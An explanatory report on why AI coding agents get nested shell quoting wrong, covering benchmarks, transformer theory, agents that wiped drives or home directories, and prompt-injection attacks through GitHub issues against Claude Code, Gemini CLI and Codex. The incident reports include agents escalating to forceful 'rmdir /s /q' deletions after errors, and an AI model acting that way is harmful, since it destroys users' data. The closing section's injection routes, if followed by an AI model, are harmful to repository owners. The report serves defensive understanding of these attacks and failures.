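The functional tests are rather lenient. On the 773 single-line tasks, Llama-3.2-1B passed 89.9% of the tests, but only 84.2% of its commands were valid Bash, so on at least one task in twenty it passed with a command that failed the syntax check. A language model wrote the tests. Yu and colleagues reviewed all of them by hand, but a pass is still weaker evidence than a match in QuoteBench, which compares exact final states.

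### Success with the providers' own shell tools

Agents in normal use don't have an unescaped shell inserted behind their backs. They usually send commands through a structured shell tool that the model's provider defines. Li and colleagues tested six models with such tools on the same 56 tasks, three times at each reasoning setting, and compared the native calls with raw replies:

| Model | Raw reply | Native tool call |
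|---|---|---|
| Opus-4.8 | 95.4% | 98.0% |
| Opus-5 | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| Fable-5 | 99.3% | 97.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.9% | 94.3% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 95.7% | 85.7% |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after accounting for the six comparisons and for variation between task families. Even the ten-point drop for Gemini-3.5-Flash is uncertain. The models wrote these commands in macOS sessions, but the table shows the results of running them with GNU tools. With the macOS tools, that drop was four points.

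With their providers' tools and a single attempt at each task, these models failed between 2% and 14.3% of the tasks. That is a respectable result, since most of the tasks are deliberately awkward.

### From test scores to everyday work

These percentages can't be turned into a failure rate for everyday use. Li and colleagues chose their tasks to cover known ways of going wrong, and they say their incidents don't measure how common the problem is. The incidents are all failures, and nobody counted the commands that worked or how many of those passed through a second parser. The benchmark also covers only Bash, and the model can't see an error and try again.

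A small PowerShell experiment gives some idea of what happens when models can retry after an error. For Microsoft's *Don't rewrite your CLI for agents* (2026), Waldek Mastykarz invented a command-line program that sets up online services from more than 30 values. One version took the values as separate options, such as `--region us-east-1`. The other took a single JSON text, which the agent had to quote for the shell. Five models tried each version five times on Windows.

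All 25 runs produced a correct setup with separate options, but 20 did with JSON. Three models still got every JSON run right, while MAI-Code-1-Flash got three out of five and Claude Haiku 4.5 got two. In its three failed runs, Haiku wrote correct JSON but couldn't pass it through the shell, even after trying temporary encodings, piped files and `cmd.exe`.

For the stronger models, a task with JSON cost 4 to 11 times as much as the same task with separate options, largely because of retries. When Mastykarz ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on macOS, where agents use Bash by default, the cost ratio fell from 9 to 1.5. He attributes the whole difference to how the two shells handle quotes. That is plausible, but the operating system changed along with the shell, and five runs per model are too few for precise ratios. The JSON version could also fail for reasons unrelated to quoting, such as incorrectly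 nested JSON. Still, the experiment shows that a model can hit escaping errors in run after run and end up with five correct results out of five, so the final score doesn't reflect the added cost.

Larger tests of terminal work are closer to everyday use but don't measure quoting separately from other skills. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned public recordings of people's terminal sessions into tasks and tested eight models on 200 of them. The models solved between 49.0% and 62.5%. GPT-5.5, which solved all of QuoteBench's tasks directly, solved 53.5% here. Quoting may explain some of the failures but probably not most, since in 55.3% of the failed runs the agent never used a specialised tool that the reference solution relied on.

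*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of agents doing simulated office work, comes closest to giving a failure rate for routine work. It tested Opus-4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 174 tasks at a fictional software company and 480 in banking, consulting and law. Between 4.4% and 10.8% of shell calls failed, depending on the tasks and on which other tools the agent had.

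That figure includes failures from every cause, such as a missing file or a wrong password, so the share due to quoting must be smaller. It could also leave out some quoting errors, because Mak and colleagues counted a call as successful if it reported success, even if the command had written the wrong text.

The study shows that agents have many opportunities to make quoting errors. Between 88.0% and 97.2% of the shell calls were more than a single plain command, with pipes, substitutions, loops, heredocs or several lines. Calls in the banking, consulting and law tasks often contained whole programs in another language.

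## Why models find nested escaping hard

The best-supported explanation for why models get nested escaping wrong is that their prompts don't mention the second shell. When a prompt does mention it, the strongest models fix most of their errors, but weaker ones still fail. Other plausible explanations are that models write from left to right, that they process text in chunks that can split a run of backslashes unevenly, and that their training text may contain few nested commands. These explanations rest more on analogies than on tests with shell commands. The theorems don't support the further claim that nested quoting is mathematically beyond the architecture of language models.

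### Mentioning the second shell in the prompt

In the replays described earlier, the models wrote commands for a direct `bash -c`, and the experimenters added another shell afterwards. Li and colleagues also collected new replies from the same eight models after changing one sentence of the prompt. In the new sentence, they told the models that the reply would go between double quotes in an outer `bash -c` command, but gave no advice on escaping.

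| Model | Original prompt, extra shell | New prompt, extra shell | Change in points | New prompt, no extra shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 30.4% | 91.1% | +60.7 | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.6% | 89.3% | +60.7 | 50.0% |
| Opus-5 | 30.4% | 89.3% | +58.9 | 42.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 25.0% | 80.4% | +55.4 | 33.9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 28.6% | 58.9% | +30.4 | 67.9% |
| Opus-4.8 | 26.8% | 57.1% | +30.4 | 62.5% |
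| Qwen3.5-27B | 30.4% | 30.4% | 0.0 | 83.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 19.6% | 14.3% | −5.4 | 80.4% |

With the sentence, each of the first four models recovered at least three quarters of what it had lost because of the extra shell. Gemini-3.5-Flash and Opus-4.8 recovered a little under half, and the last two models recovered nothing.

The last column shows that the six models with gains really did rewrite their commands for a second shell. When the experimenters ran those commands without it, the success rates were 28.6 to 64.3 points lower than for commands written for the direct route. For example, this command prints the right text if it passes through an outer double-quoted shell, which removes the backslash:

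```
printf '%s\n' 'Run \$(date) daily'
```

Without the outer shell, the single quotes preserve the backslash and it ends up in the output.

The sentence helped much more with some tasks than with others. Across the eight models, success rose by 50.0 points for writing JSON and 46.9 for replacing text with `sed`, but only 18.8 for hostile file names and 15.6 for counting matches with `grep`. It fell by 12.5 points for finding files by pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that models adapt best when the hazard is explicit. The awkward characters in a JSON task are in the request itself, whereas some of those in a file search may come from the model's own command, such as the dollar sign of a loop variable, and are probably easier to overlook.

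### Advice on escaping and a different wrapper

A model could fail despite the warning because it doesn't know the quoting rules, or because it knows them but doesn't apply them. Two further experiments by Li and colleagues provide evidence on this. In the first, they added advice on escaping to the prompt. In the second, they ran each reply in two wrappers, one with double quotes and one with single quotes. In the column headings below, the first word is the kind of quote named in the prompt and the second is the kind used in the wrapper. The figures are tasks solved out of 56.

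| Model | Double / double | Double / double, with advice | Double / single | Single / single | Single / double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 54 | 49 | 7 | 53 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 53 | 8 | 54 | 8 |
| Opus-5 | 52 | 54 | 8 | 45 | 16 |
| Sonnet-4.6 | 32 | 46 | 11 | 23 | 16 |
| Opus-4.8 | 30 | 34 | 11 | 23 | 18 |
| Haiku-4.5 | 25 | 32 | 13 | 20 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17 | 18 | 11 | 11 | 17 |
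| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 7 | 8 | 19 | 9 | 19 |

Advice helped the mid-ranked models most. Sonnet-4.6 solved 14 more tasks with it, and Haiku-4.5 solved seven more. The top three models showed small differences in both directions, and the bottom two gained one task each. The pattern depends mainly on Sonnet and Haiku, because Opus-4.8 gained four tasks, the same as GPT-5.5. This experiment used fresh replies to the previous experiment's prompt, and GPT-5.6-sol solved 54 tasks this time compared with 51 before, so a difference of three or four tasks could be chance.

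In the wrapper experiment, GPT-5.6-sol solved 53 tasks when the prompt correctly named single quotes, but only 10 of the same replies worked when placed in double quotes. If the model had learned only to add more backslashes whenever a prompt mentions nesting, the two numbers would be closer. The top three models have evidently learned the rules for both kinds of quote and apply the ones for the quotes named in the prompt.

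Qwen3.5-27B solved 17 tasks in double quotes and 11 in single quotes, regardless of which type of quotes the prompt named. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did worse in whichever type the prompt named. Not knowing the type of quotes therefore can't be the main problem for these two models.

### More reasoning before the answer

Many models can produce intermediate text before they answer, and users can often set how much. With the prompt that mentioned the double-quoted shell, Opus-4.8 solved 39.3% of the tasks at its lowest setting and 94.6% at its highest, while its average output grew from 835 to 6,960 tokens (short chunks of text that a model reads or writes as single units). Opus-5 went from 60.7% to 100% at its second-highest setting.

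Other models gained nothing from extra reasoning. Gemini-3.1-Pro solved 91.1% at all three of its settings. Qwen3.5-27B solved 28.6% with its thinking mode on or off, although turning it on raised its average output from 20 tokens to 7,489. *Local LLMs for NL2Bash* (Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens, 2026) tested 22 open models of up to 32 billion parameters on simpler Bash tasks and found that asking for step-by-step reasoning could lower scores.

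In the earlier replays, more reasoning made almost no difference when the prompt did not mention the extra shell. Reasoning can help a model apply what it knows about the parsers, but it can't reveal one the prompt doesn't mention. A model that escaped for the extra shell anyway would break its command on the direct route.

Li and colleagues used one reply per task at each setting, so small differences between neighbouring settings could easily be noise. The rise for Opus-4.8 is too large to be noise. A label such as "high" also stands for different amounts of text at different companies.

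### Choosing the outer quote first

A language model writes from left to right and can't go back to change a token. Once it has written `ssh host "`, it must use double quotes and the escaping they require, perhaps before it has worked out the inner command. A person who noticed halfway through that single quotes would be easier could go back and change them.

If this is a major cause of errors, reasoning should help, because the model can draft the inner command before it starts the answer. The results for Opus-4.8 and Opus-5 fit that prediction. But reasoning also lets a model count backslashes and check its work, so the gains don't show that this is a major cause.

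Early commitment also can't explain all the failures in the disclosure experiment. The wrapper had already fixed the outer quotes and the request contained the text to be written, so the model had both before it produced its first token. It still had to choose the inner quotes, so early commitment could still explain some of the failures. A proper test would compare commands that a model writes from left to right with commands whose inner part it writes before the wrapper.

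### Runs of backslashes as tokens

A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, often turns a run of identical characters into a single token. *Failure by Interference* (2025) tested whether models close parentheses correctly in Python code. Every tokeniser in the study had single tokens for runs of one to four closing parentheses and split longer runs into several tokens. All the models were perfect when the line needed one or two parentheses, but most did badly with three or four, and every GPT-2 model scored zero with four. Length alone doesn't seem to explain this, because in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025), CodeLlama-7b did worse with three parentheses than with four.

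Backslashes could cause similar trouble. A literal dollar sign needs 1, 3 or 7 backslashes before it to pass through one, two or three layers of double quotes. If the vocabulary has separate tokens for runs of different lengths, the model has to pick the right length in one step. However, the parenthesis studies used small, older models and did not test backslashes.

QuoteBench provides weak evidence against the idea. A single-quoted wrapper mostly needs the splice `'\''`, while a double-quoted one needs backslashes before quotes, dollar signs and other backslashes. If backslash runs were the main obstacle, models should find the double-quoted wrapper harder, but six of the eight models did better with it when the prompt named the right quotes. The evidence is weak because the wrappers differ in other ways too.

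### Training text and tool descriptions

Models may find nested escaping hard because they saw little of it in training, since most shell commands in manuals and tutorials are for a single shell. The high scores on the direct route fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that escaping for two shells takes more steps and so offers more chances for error. The role of training text remains a guess until someone counts the nested commands in a training set or trains models on different amounts of them.

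There is more evidence about the role of tool descriptions. Some harnesses pass the `command` field to a shell and others don't, and if the description doesn't specify which, the model has to guess. A public Codex bug report, which Li and colleagues cite, attributes the quotes that models put around shell operators to this ambiguity. In `date '|' cat`, for example, the quotes turn the pipe into an ordinary argument.

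In the disclosure experiment, the six responsive models lost 28.6 points or more when the prompt described a second shell that didn't exist, so a description can matter a great deal. But that description was clear and false, and nobody knows how often the vaguer wording of real tools misleads a model. The models tested did well with their providers' own shell tools, so those tools' descriptions seem to be good enough, at least for direct execution.

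### The argument from Dyck languages

*Indent Is All You Need*, a blog post translated from Chinese, claims that matching quotes and parentheses in Bash is a Dyck language problem, a kind of problem that is inherently hard for transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. According to the post, Python is easier because each line's indentation records how deeply it is nested.

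The post has no measurements, and everyday experience with agents doesn't settle the question because it mixes quoting problems with others. For example, in the blog post *LLMs struggle with the shell, too* (2026), a programmer complains about agents that change to the wrong directory or forget to rebuild a program.

A Dyck language is a set of strings in which every bracket closes in the right order. Dyck-k has k kinds of bracket, so Dyck-2 can include `([])` but not `([)]`. The obvious way to check a string is to keep a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing the top one when its matching closing bracket appears.

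A transformer has a fixed number of layers and no stack. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position collect information from others. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves two limits on what this design can do.

One result applies to hard attention, a simplified version in which each attention unit attends only to the position with the highest score. For any such transformer, fixing a suitable small share of the input symbols makes the output depend on at most c of the others, where c does not grow with the length of the input. The symbols that are not fixed can still determine whether the string is balanced, so the transformer must misjudge some long strings, even in Dyck-1, which has only one type of bracket.

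Real models use soft attention, which gives every position some weight. For these, Hahn showed that changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the final activation, from which the model makes its prediction, by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. Suppose somebody replaces an early `(` with `[`. The correct closing bracket changes, but in a very long string the activation hardly moves, so the model can't confidently prefer one bracket in one case and the other in the next. Its cross-entropy, which measures how little probability it gives to the correct next symbol, therefore stays above the best possible value. As n grows, the gap is at least

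```
P₀ · (1 − p) · log 2
```

P₀ is a lower bound on the probability that the string so far ends in a closing bracket and still has an unclosed bracket, 1 − p is the probability that the next symbol is a closing bracket, and log 2 is the loss from guessing between two kinds of bracket.

This result limits the model's confidence but does not prove that the model will pick the wrong bracket. Hahn notes that proving equally strong limits on accuracy for soft attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

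### Bounded depth and the TC0 ceiling

However, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that a hard-attention transformer with D + 1 layers can recognise Dyck-k if the nesting never goes deeper than D. Each of the first D layers pairs up the innermost brackets still unmatched, and the next layer ignores them. With soft attention, two layers are enough to generate the language at any fixed depth. The first computes each position's depth, and the second uses it to find the most recent unclosed bracket. Both constructions need numerical precision that grows with log n.

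Yao and colleagues can extend the two-layer design to unlimited depth under extra assumptions, such as giving the network the length of the input. They overcome the soft-attention limit with layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step that can magnify small differences. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, did the same for PARITY, the problem of deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s.

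A transformer does not always learn what it can represent. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) trained small networks on Dyck-2, and the better of two versions reached only 58.82% accuracy on long strings. Yao and colleagues trained networks on strings of bounded depth. These were nearly perfect on strings longer than those in training, but only with a suitable position encoding; two standard encodings did not generalise well.

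*Indent Is All You Need* relies on a different limit, the complexity class TC0, which contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates, including majority gates. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers that answer without intermediate text stay within TC0 if their precision grows only logarithmically with input length.

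But Dyck languages are also in TC0. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) points out that first-order logic with majority, another upper limit on transformers, can define Dyck-k for every k. Neither limit rules out that transformers can recognise these languages, or guarantees that they can. C-RASP, a weaker logic, defines only languages that some transformer can recognise, but it can't express Dyck-k for two or more kinds of bracket.

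Intermediate reasoning expands the range of problems a transformer can solve in principle. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that, in one standard theoretical model, a transformer that may write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

### Is Bash quoting a Dyck language?

Unlike a bracket, a quotation mark in Bash can both open and close a quoted section, and the other kind of mark is usually plain text inside it. In `"it's"`, for example, the apostrophe needs no partner. A reader can follow the quoting of a simple command with a handful of states and no stack, remembering only whether the current position is outside quotes, inside single quotes or inside double quotes, and whether a backslash came just before.

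If a command contains only letters and apostrophes, the quotes are closed exactly when the number of apostrophes is even, so checking that they are closed is the PARITY problem. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) reports that transformers failed in practice to learn PARITY, even for strings of 2 to 50 symbols. Yet current models get the quotes right in nearly all of QuoteBench's direct tasks, so this difficulty doesn't seem to hold them back with ordinary commands.

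Command substitution in Bash does nest like brackets. In `echo "$(echo "$(date)")"`, each `$(` needs its own closing parenthesis and starts a fresh quoting context. But a single shell parses the whole line, and the inner quotes don't need backslashes.

Escaping for several interpreters requires rewriting characters instead of matching them. For literal text, the backslash counts given earlier are a fixed substitution table for each number of layers, and using it requires no memory of earlier characters. Deciding which interpreter each character is meant for is harder. A dollar sign that the second shell should expand needs one backslash, while one that should stay literal needs three. A model can't make that choice if it doesn't know how many interpreters will read the text, which is why the one-sentence disclosure helps so much.

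The theorems about unlimited depth and ever longer strings imply little about commands with two or three layers. At that depth, when the extra shell was in place and the prompt mentioned it, GPT-5.5, Opus-5 and Fable-5 each solved all 56 tasks at their best reasoning settings, including eight that simulate a further shell on a remote machine.

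## Data lost through escaping errors without an attacker

In February 2026 a developer asked GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from OpenAI, for a PowerShell script to remove `__pycache__` folders, where Python keeps compiled code. The script emptied the developer's F: drive, including project files and Docker data. The technology site Gizmochina, citing the developer's Reddit post, reports that the developer recovered some data from backups but lost much of the drive's contents.

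Herter (2026), in *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*, attributes the data loss to an escaping error. The script escaped quotation marks inside a string with a backslash instead of the backtick PowerShell requires, and the Windows command line interpreted the backslash as the root directory of the current drive.

### From PowerShell to cmd.exe to rmdir

The script used PowerShell to start `cmd.exe`, which ran `rmdir`, its command for removing directories. Neither article prints the line, but two forum reports described below contain commands of this kind in full. The following line has the same form, with an `echo` added so that it prints the deletion command instead of running it:

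```
cmd /c "echo rmdir /s /q \"F:\app\__pycache__\""
```

The option `/s` makes `rmdir` delete everything inside the directory, and `/q` stops it from asking first. In Windows PowerShell 5.1, the version that comes with Windows, the text goes through these stages:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| arguments after PowerShell has parsed the line | `/c` and `echo rmdir /s /q \` and `F:\app\__pycache__\` |
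| what `cmd.exe` receives after `/c` | `"echo rmdir /s /q \" F:\app\__pycache__\` |
| after `cmd.exe` strips the quotation marks | `echo rmdir /s /q \ F:\app\__pycache__\` |
| directories `rmdir` would delete without the `echo` | `\` and `F:\app\__pycache__\` |

PowerShell treats the backslash as an ordinary character, so the quotation mark after it closes the string. The string now ends in a stray backslash, and the path becomes a separate argument. PowerShell puts quotation marks around this string because it contains spaces, and `cmd.exe` removes them. `rmdir` accepts several directories, and the first one it receives is `\`.

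The two articles describe a path that was reduced to a backslash. Under the shells' rules, the command still targets the intended folder, but only after the root of the drive. Itdaily's *ChatGPT Codex erases hard drive after minor typo* reports that the deletion ran on every pass of a loop. This is consistent with the shells' rules, because the root would be the first target each time, whichever cache folder the loop had reached.

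A lone backslash means the root of the shell's current drive, so the same mistake can empty F: for one user and D: for another.

### The same command in other reports

An earlier loss of an F: drive involved Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The user's report, *Possible catastrophic deletion triggered by Remove-Item path expansion in Cursor*, lists the four commands the agent ran. The first used PowerShell's `Remove-Item` on a folder called `[episodeId]`. With the `-Path` option, PowerShell reads square brackets as a wildcard for a single character, so the command probably matched nothing. Another option suppressed any error. After two more attempts, the agent switched to running `rmdir` through `cmd /c`, with backslashes before the inner quotes.

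The fourth command is a more likely cause of the data loss than `Remove-Item`, which the user suspected. According to the steps in the table, the fourth command would have started at the root of the drive.

A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, describes a Codex agent that tried to delete a small test folder named `qa,comma` with a command of the same form. The user reported that the command timed out after about 14 seconds and that almost everything in the workspace on the E: drive was gone, although its top directory survived. The user also reported that a second attempt to delete the folder failed because Windows couldn't find it.

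A small folder should disappear almost instantly, so the user inferred that the command had been deleting something much larger, perhaps because `rmdir` lost its last argument and defaulted to the current directory. The post describes its steps for reproducing the fault as a hypothesis.

The inference about size is sound, but the suggested target is doubtful. `rmdir` has no default directory and gives a syntax error without one. Whatever the folder's name, the backslash-quote pair would again have produced `\`, which here means the root of E:. A deletion from the root would normally damage other folders on the drive, and the post mentions no such damage. The timeout may have ended the deletion early, or a sandbox may have confined it to the workspace.

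An OpenAI staff member, who signed as Taylor, agreed that the command might have deleted far more than the intended folder. Taylor mentioned similar reports in another thread, escalated the case for investigation and asked for logs or steps to reproduce the problem, but did not confirm a cause.

Cursor's staff have been more definite. In *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, a user reported losing about 300 GB while using Anthropic's Opus 4.7. A staff member called the problem "a known class of bugs on Windows", in which differences between the two shells' quoting rules can cut the path down to the drive root. Staff gave the same explanation for a lost D: drive in *Agent wiped D: drive instead of deleting one folder*, where the model was Grok 4.6. Losses that fit this pattern have involved models from three companies, so the problem isn't specific to GPT-5.3-Codex.

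### A session log run as a Bash script

A shell can also destroy files when an agent gives it data in place of a program. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an August 2026 bug report about Codex on Windows. A user asked the agent to inspect logs of earlier sessions, and it wrote a command that passed a log file to Bash as a script. The first record in the log contained the model's own instructions, including an example of a forbidden command that deletes the home directory. Bash ran the example as a command because it was enclosed in backticks.

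The log was in JSON, whose double quotes don't stop command substitution. A harmless log line shows the effect:

```
{"instructions": "Never run `date` here"}
```

If Bash reads this line as a script, it runs `date` before looking for a command called `{instructions:`, which doesn't exist, so the error comes too late to stop `date` from running. According to Vaughan, the agent's command in the reported case also discarded error messages and ignored the exit status.

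Vaughan thinks the file escaped Codex's sandbox because it appeared in the command where the program name goes. That is questionable, since a sandbox around a shell would normally also cover any script the shell runs.

### The $HOME deletions of July 2026

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, users reported deletions that had a different cause. Investor Matt Shumer said the model had deleted almost all of his Mac's files, and software engineer Bruno Lemos said it had deleted his production database, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*.

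Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes an explanation by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports". Most commonly, the user had enabled full access and run Codex without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to define a temporary directory by overriding `$HOME`, the variable that holds the path of the user's home directory, and deleted `$HOME` itself by mistake.

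Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the commands, but two harmless lines show how such a mistake can happen:

```
HOME=/tmp/job date
echo "$HOME"
```

The first line gives `date` a temporary home directory, but the setting applies only to that command, so the second line prints the user's real home directory. The same problem can occur if a model sets the variable in one tool call and uses it in the next, because the setting is lost if the harness starts a new shell for each call.

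A clean-up command that used `"$HOME"` on the second line would be correctly quoted but still delete the wrong directory. Better escaping would not have prevented these losses, because the error was in the variable's value. Sottiaux's explanation does not obviously cover Lemos's database, but it described only the most common case.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare but said they should not happen even in unprotected mode. OpenAI planned to update the developer message, guide more users to safer permission settings, add safeguards and publish a post-mortem, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*.

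### Why a small slip destroys so much

An agent that gives `cat` the wrong path usually gets an error message, but the options `/s` and `/q` remove the protections in `rmdir`. Without `/s`, `rmdir` deletes only empty directories, so the stray backslash would only have caused an error. With `/s` alone, `rmdir` shows the directory's name and asks for confirmation. Because it asks after both shells have finished parsing, the user would have been asked about `\`.

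Asking the user to approve the command before it runs is a much weaker safeguard, because the user sees the command as the model wrote it, with the intended folder in it. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a Cursor staff member conceded that reviewing the command doesn't catch this case well, because the path's collapse "isn't visible at a glance". `rmdir` also bypasses the Recycle Bin.

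Empty values cause similar damage on other systems. Bash replaces an unset variable with nothing, so `echo "$dir/"` prints `/`, the root of the file system. By default, GNU `rm`, the Unix command for deleting files, does not delete `/` recursively, but it doesn't protect the home directory. Bash also replaces an unquoted `~` with the home directory, even if the writer means a folder named `~`. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, calls a December 2025 home-directory deletion "The Tilde That Wiped a Mac".

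The damage an agent can do depends on its permissions. An agent normally runs under the user's account and can delete whatever the user can. In the 300 GB case, Cursor's staff said that Cursor had no filesystem sandbox on Windows. OpenAI had to build its own for Codex because none of the existing Windows tools met its requirements. In the Grok case, Windows's locks on the folders of running programs were the main limit on the deletion.

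Before that deletion, the agent had tried to remove files it had downloaded, but Windows blocked the attempt because one of the programs was still running. The agent then used `rmdir` through `cmd.exe`, as the earlier Cursor agent had done after `Remove-Item` failed. An agent that responds to errors with more forceful commands is most likely to use the risky form after something has already gone wrong.

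### How far to trust the reports

User reports are fairly good evidence that files disappeared. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a long thread on OpenAI's forum that began in March 2026, one user reported that free space on the C: drive had increased massively and that a disk check found no errors. Others reported losing about 240, 370 and 700 GB.

The same thread is poor evidence about causes. Most posts don't include the command, and the first user couldn't supply logs because the deletion had removed them too. That user blamed the Codex app for Windows because they had never lost files when using Codex in a code editor, but another user lost an F: drive while using Codex in the editor WebStorm. Any of these losses could have come from a quoting error, a wrong variable or the model choosing the wrong folder.

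The three news articles on the February case all go back to one Reddit post, so they don't corroborate each other. Techzine says that GPT-5.6 accidentally cleared the `$HOME` variable, but Sottiaux said that it deleted `$HOME`, which is a different error. Replies from the companies are stronger evidence than news coverage, but in the Grok case Cursor's staff wrote only that the user's description "sounds like" the quoting bug and did not cite a log. The two cases with a full command are the best supported, because anyone can check the command against the shells' rules.

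None of this shows how often such losses happen. Nobody has published how many deletions agents carry out on Windows, or how many of those go through two shells, and people whose clean-up worked have no reason to post about it. OpenAI called the problem "extremely rare" but gave no number.

### Safeguards for commands that delete files

The simplest protection against the backslash error is to avoid `cmd.exe`. The `qa,comma` report recommends PowerShell's `Remove-Item` with `-LiteralPath` and an absolute path. `-LiteralPath` also treats square brackets as ordinary characters, so with it the first command in the earlier Cursor case could have worked, and the agent would have had no reason to try `rmdir`. Herter notes that native PowerShell commands can also wipe a drive if given the wrong path.

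The report therefore also asks for a check of the target before any recursive deletion. The software should resolve the path to its final absolute form and refuse to delete if the result is empty or is a drive root, the workspace, its parent or the current directory. Given the July incident, it should also refuse to delete the home directory. Resolving the path includes following links, because a folder inside the workspace can link to a location outside it. SC Media UK reported another loss involving junctions, a type of directory link in Windows, in *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

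The check has to use the path that the deleting program will receive. A check that looks for `F:\app\__pycache__` in the model's command would have approved the February deletion. Cursor has a File-Deletion Protection setting, but its staff say it doesn't yet cover every variant of quoting. A separate deletion tool that takes a single path and doesn't use a shell would avoid the problem, because the checked path and the deleted path would be the same.

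A preview can catch mistakes that a list of forbidden directories misses. One Cursor user suggested that the agent first list the files, with their count and total size, and ask the user before deleting anything if the total is large or any file is outside the project. For a shell command, the preview has to go through the same chain of shells as the deletion, like the `echo` version above. A preview run directly in PowerShell would show the right folder and miss the fault.

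Software can also make deletion reversible. Users in the long OpenAI thread asked for agents to move files to the Recycle Bin by default, and the developer of a third-party tool said it takes a snapshot before a destructive command and blocks commands it can't undo. A backup on a drive that the agent can't write to helps recover files whatever caused the loss, and logs kept there would still show which command ran.

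An agent should stop when a deletion fails or takes unexpectedly long. The `qa,comma` report proposes that an agent treat a timeout during a recursive delete as possible data loss, and that it neither retry the command nor clean up further. Stopping also improves the chance of recovery, since deleted data often stays on a disk until something overwrites it. The user who lost 300 GB recovered about 250 GB with a recovery program, but most of the files were corrupted.

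## How an attacker's text reaches the shell

The developers who lost their drives had no attacker to blame. Someone who wants a particular command to run can exploit the same quoting mistakes, and can sometimes succeed even when every quote is right. An attacker's text can reach the shell by four routes, which differ in where the boundary between data and code fails:

| Route | What goes wrong | Would correct quoting stop it? |
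|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | The model obeys an outsider's text and writes the command itself | no |
| A copied value | The model puts an outsider's file name, branch name or issue title into a command with the wrong quotes | yes |
| A string built by other software | The harness or a tool puts an outsider's value into a shell string, and the model makes no mistake | yes |
| A value read as an option | A permitted program treats an outsider's value as an option | no |

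An attack can combine these. For example, hidden instructions can lead a model to send a dangerous value to a tool that builds its shell command unsafely. The distinction still matters because a developer can correct the code that builds the command, but a model that follows a stranger's instructions has no faulty line of code to correct.

### Instructions in a GitHub issue

Almost anyone can open an issue (a public bug report or request) in someone else's project on GitHub. Some projects use an agent to read and label new issues and look for duplicates. The agent runs in GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, on a temporary machine called a runner. The runner often holds access tokens for the repository and the model provider.

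Novee Security attacked three command-line agents set up this way: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. According to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, instructions hidden in an issue could make Claude Code run code on the runner, which might expose tokens and let the attacker change the repository. OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues ran Codex more than once, and an attacker could use the first run to create a file that manipulated the second.

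eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that the targets were the vendors' own repositories. The vendors shipped similar default settings to their customers, so other projects could inherit the weakness. All three companies issued fixes, but Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

The attacker's text often gets into the prompt through a template. The security company Aikido warns about GitHub workflows that insert an issue's title directly into a prompt. GitHub fills in the template before the step starts, so the model receives the title as part of its instructions. If a project used the same template in a shell script instead, GitHub would paste the title into the script before Bash read it, and Bash would parse any metacharacters in the title.

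One of the Gemini flaws let an attacker run commands without persuading the model. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* describes a crafted settings file in a repository that could execute commands on the CI machine before the sandbox started. Google fixed the flaw in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and in version 0.1.22 of the matching GitHub Action. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an advisory on the same two products, rates the severity 10.0 out of 10 and attributes the problem to weaknesses in workspace trust and in the list of allowed tools. SC Media instead links a score of 10.0 to the agent's ability to read credentials from its parent process, so the news coverage may have merged several findings.

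The fixes close particular paths from an issue to the runner, but the model still has no reliable way to tell a bug report from an instruction. In its *Exploit Brief*, the AI Now Institute showed that Claude Code and Codex, with automatic approval turned on, could run an attacker's program while checking a library for security problems.

### A title or branch name that the model copies

An attacker can also leave the model's instructions alone and supply only a value that the model will need. Issue titles on GitHub often contain backticks, because programmers use them to mark code. Suppose an agent fixes an issue with the title *Correct the `date` format* and reuses the title as its commit message:

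```
git commit -m "Correct the `date` format"
```

As in the earlier `echo` example, Bash runs `date`, and the commit succeeds with the current time in its message. Whoever wrote that title probably meant no harm, but an attacker could put a different command between the backticks. Git also accepts `$(date)` as a branch name, so branch names are no safer.

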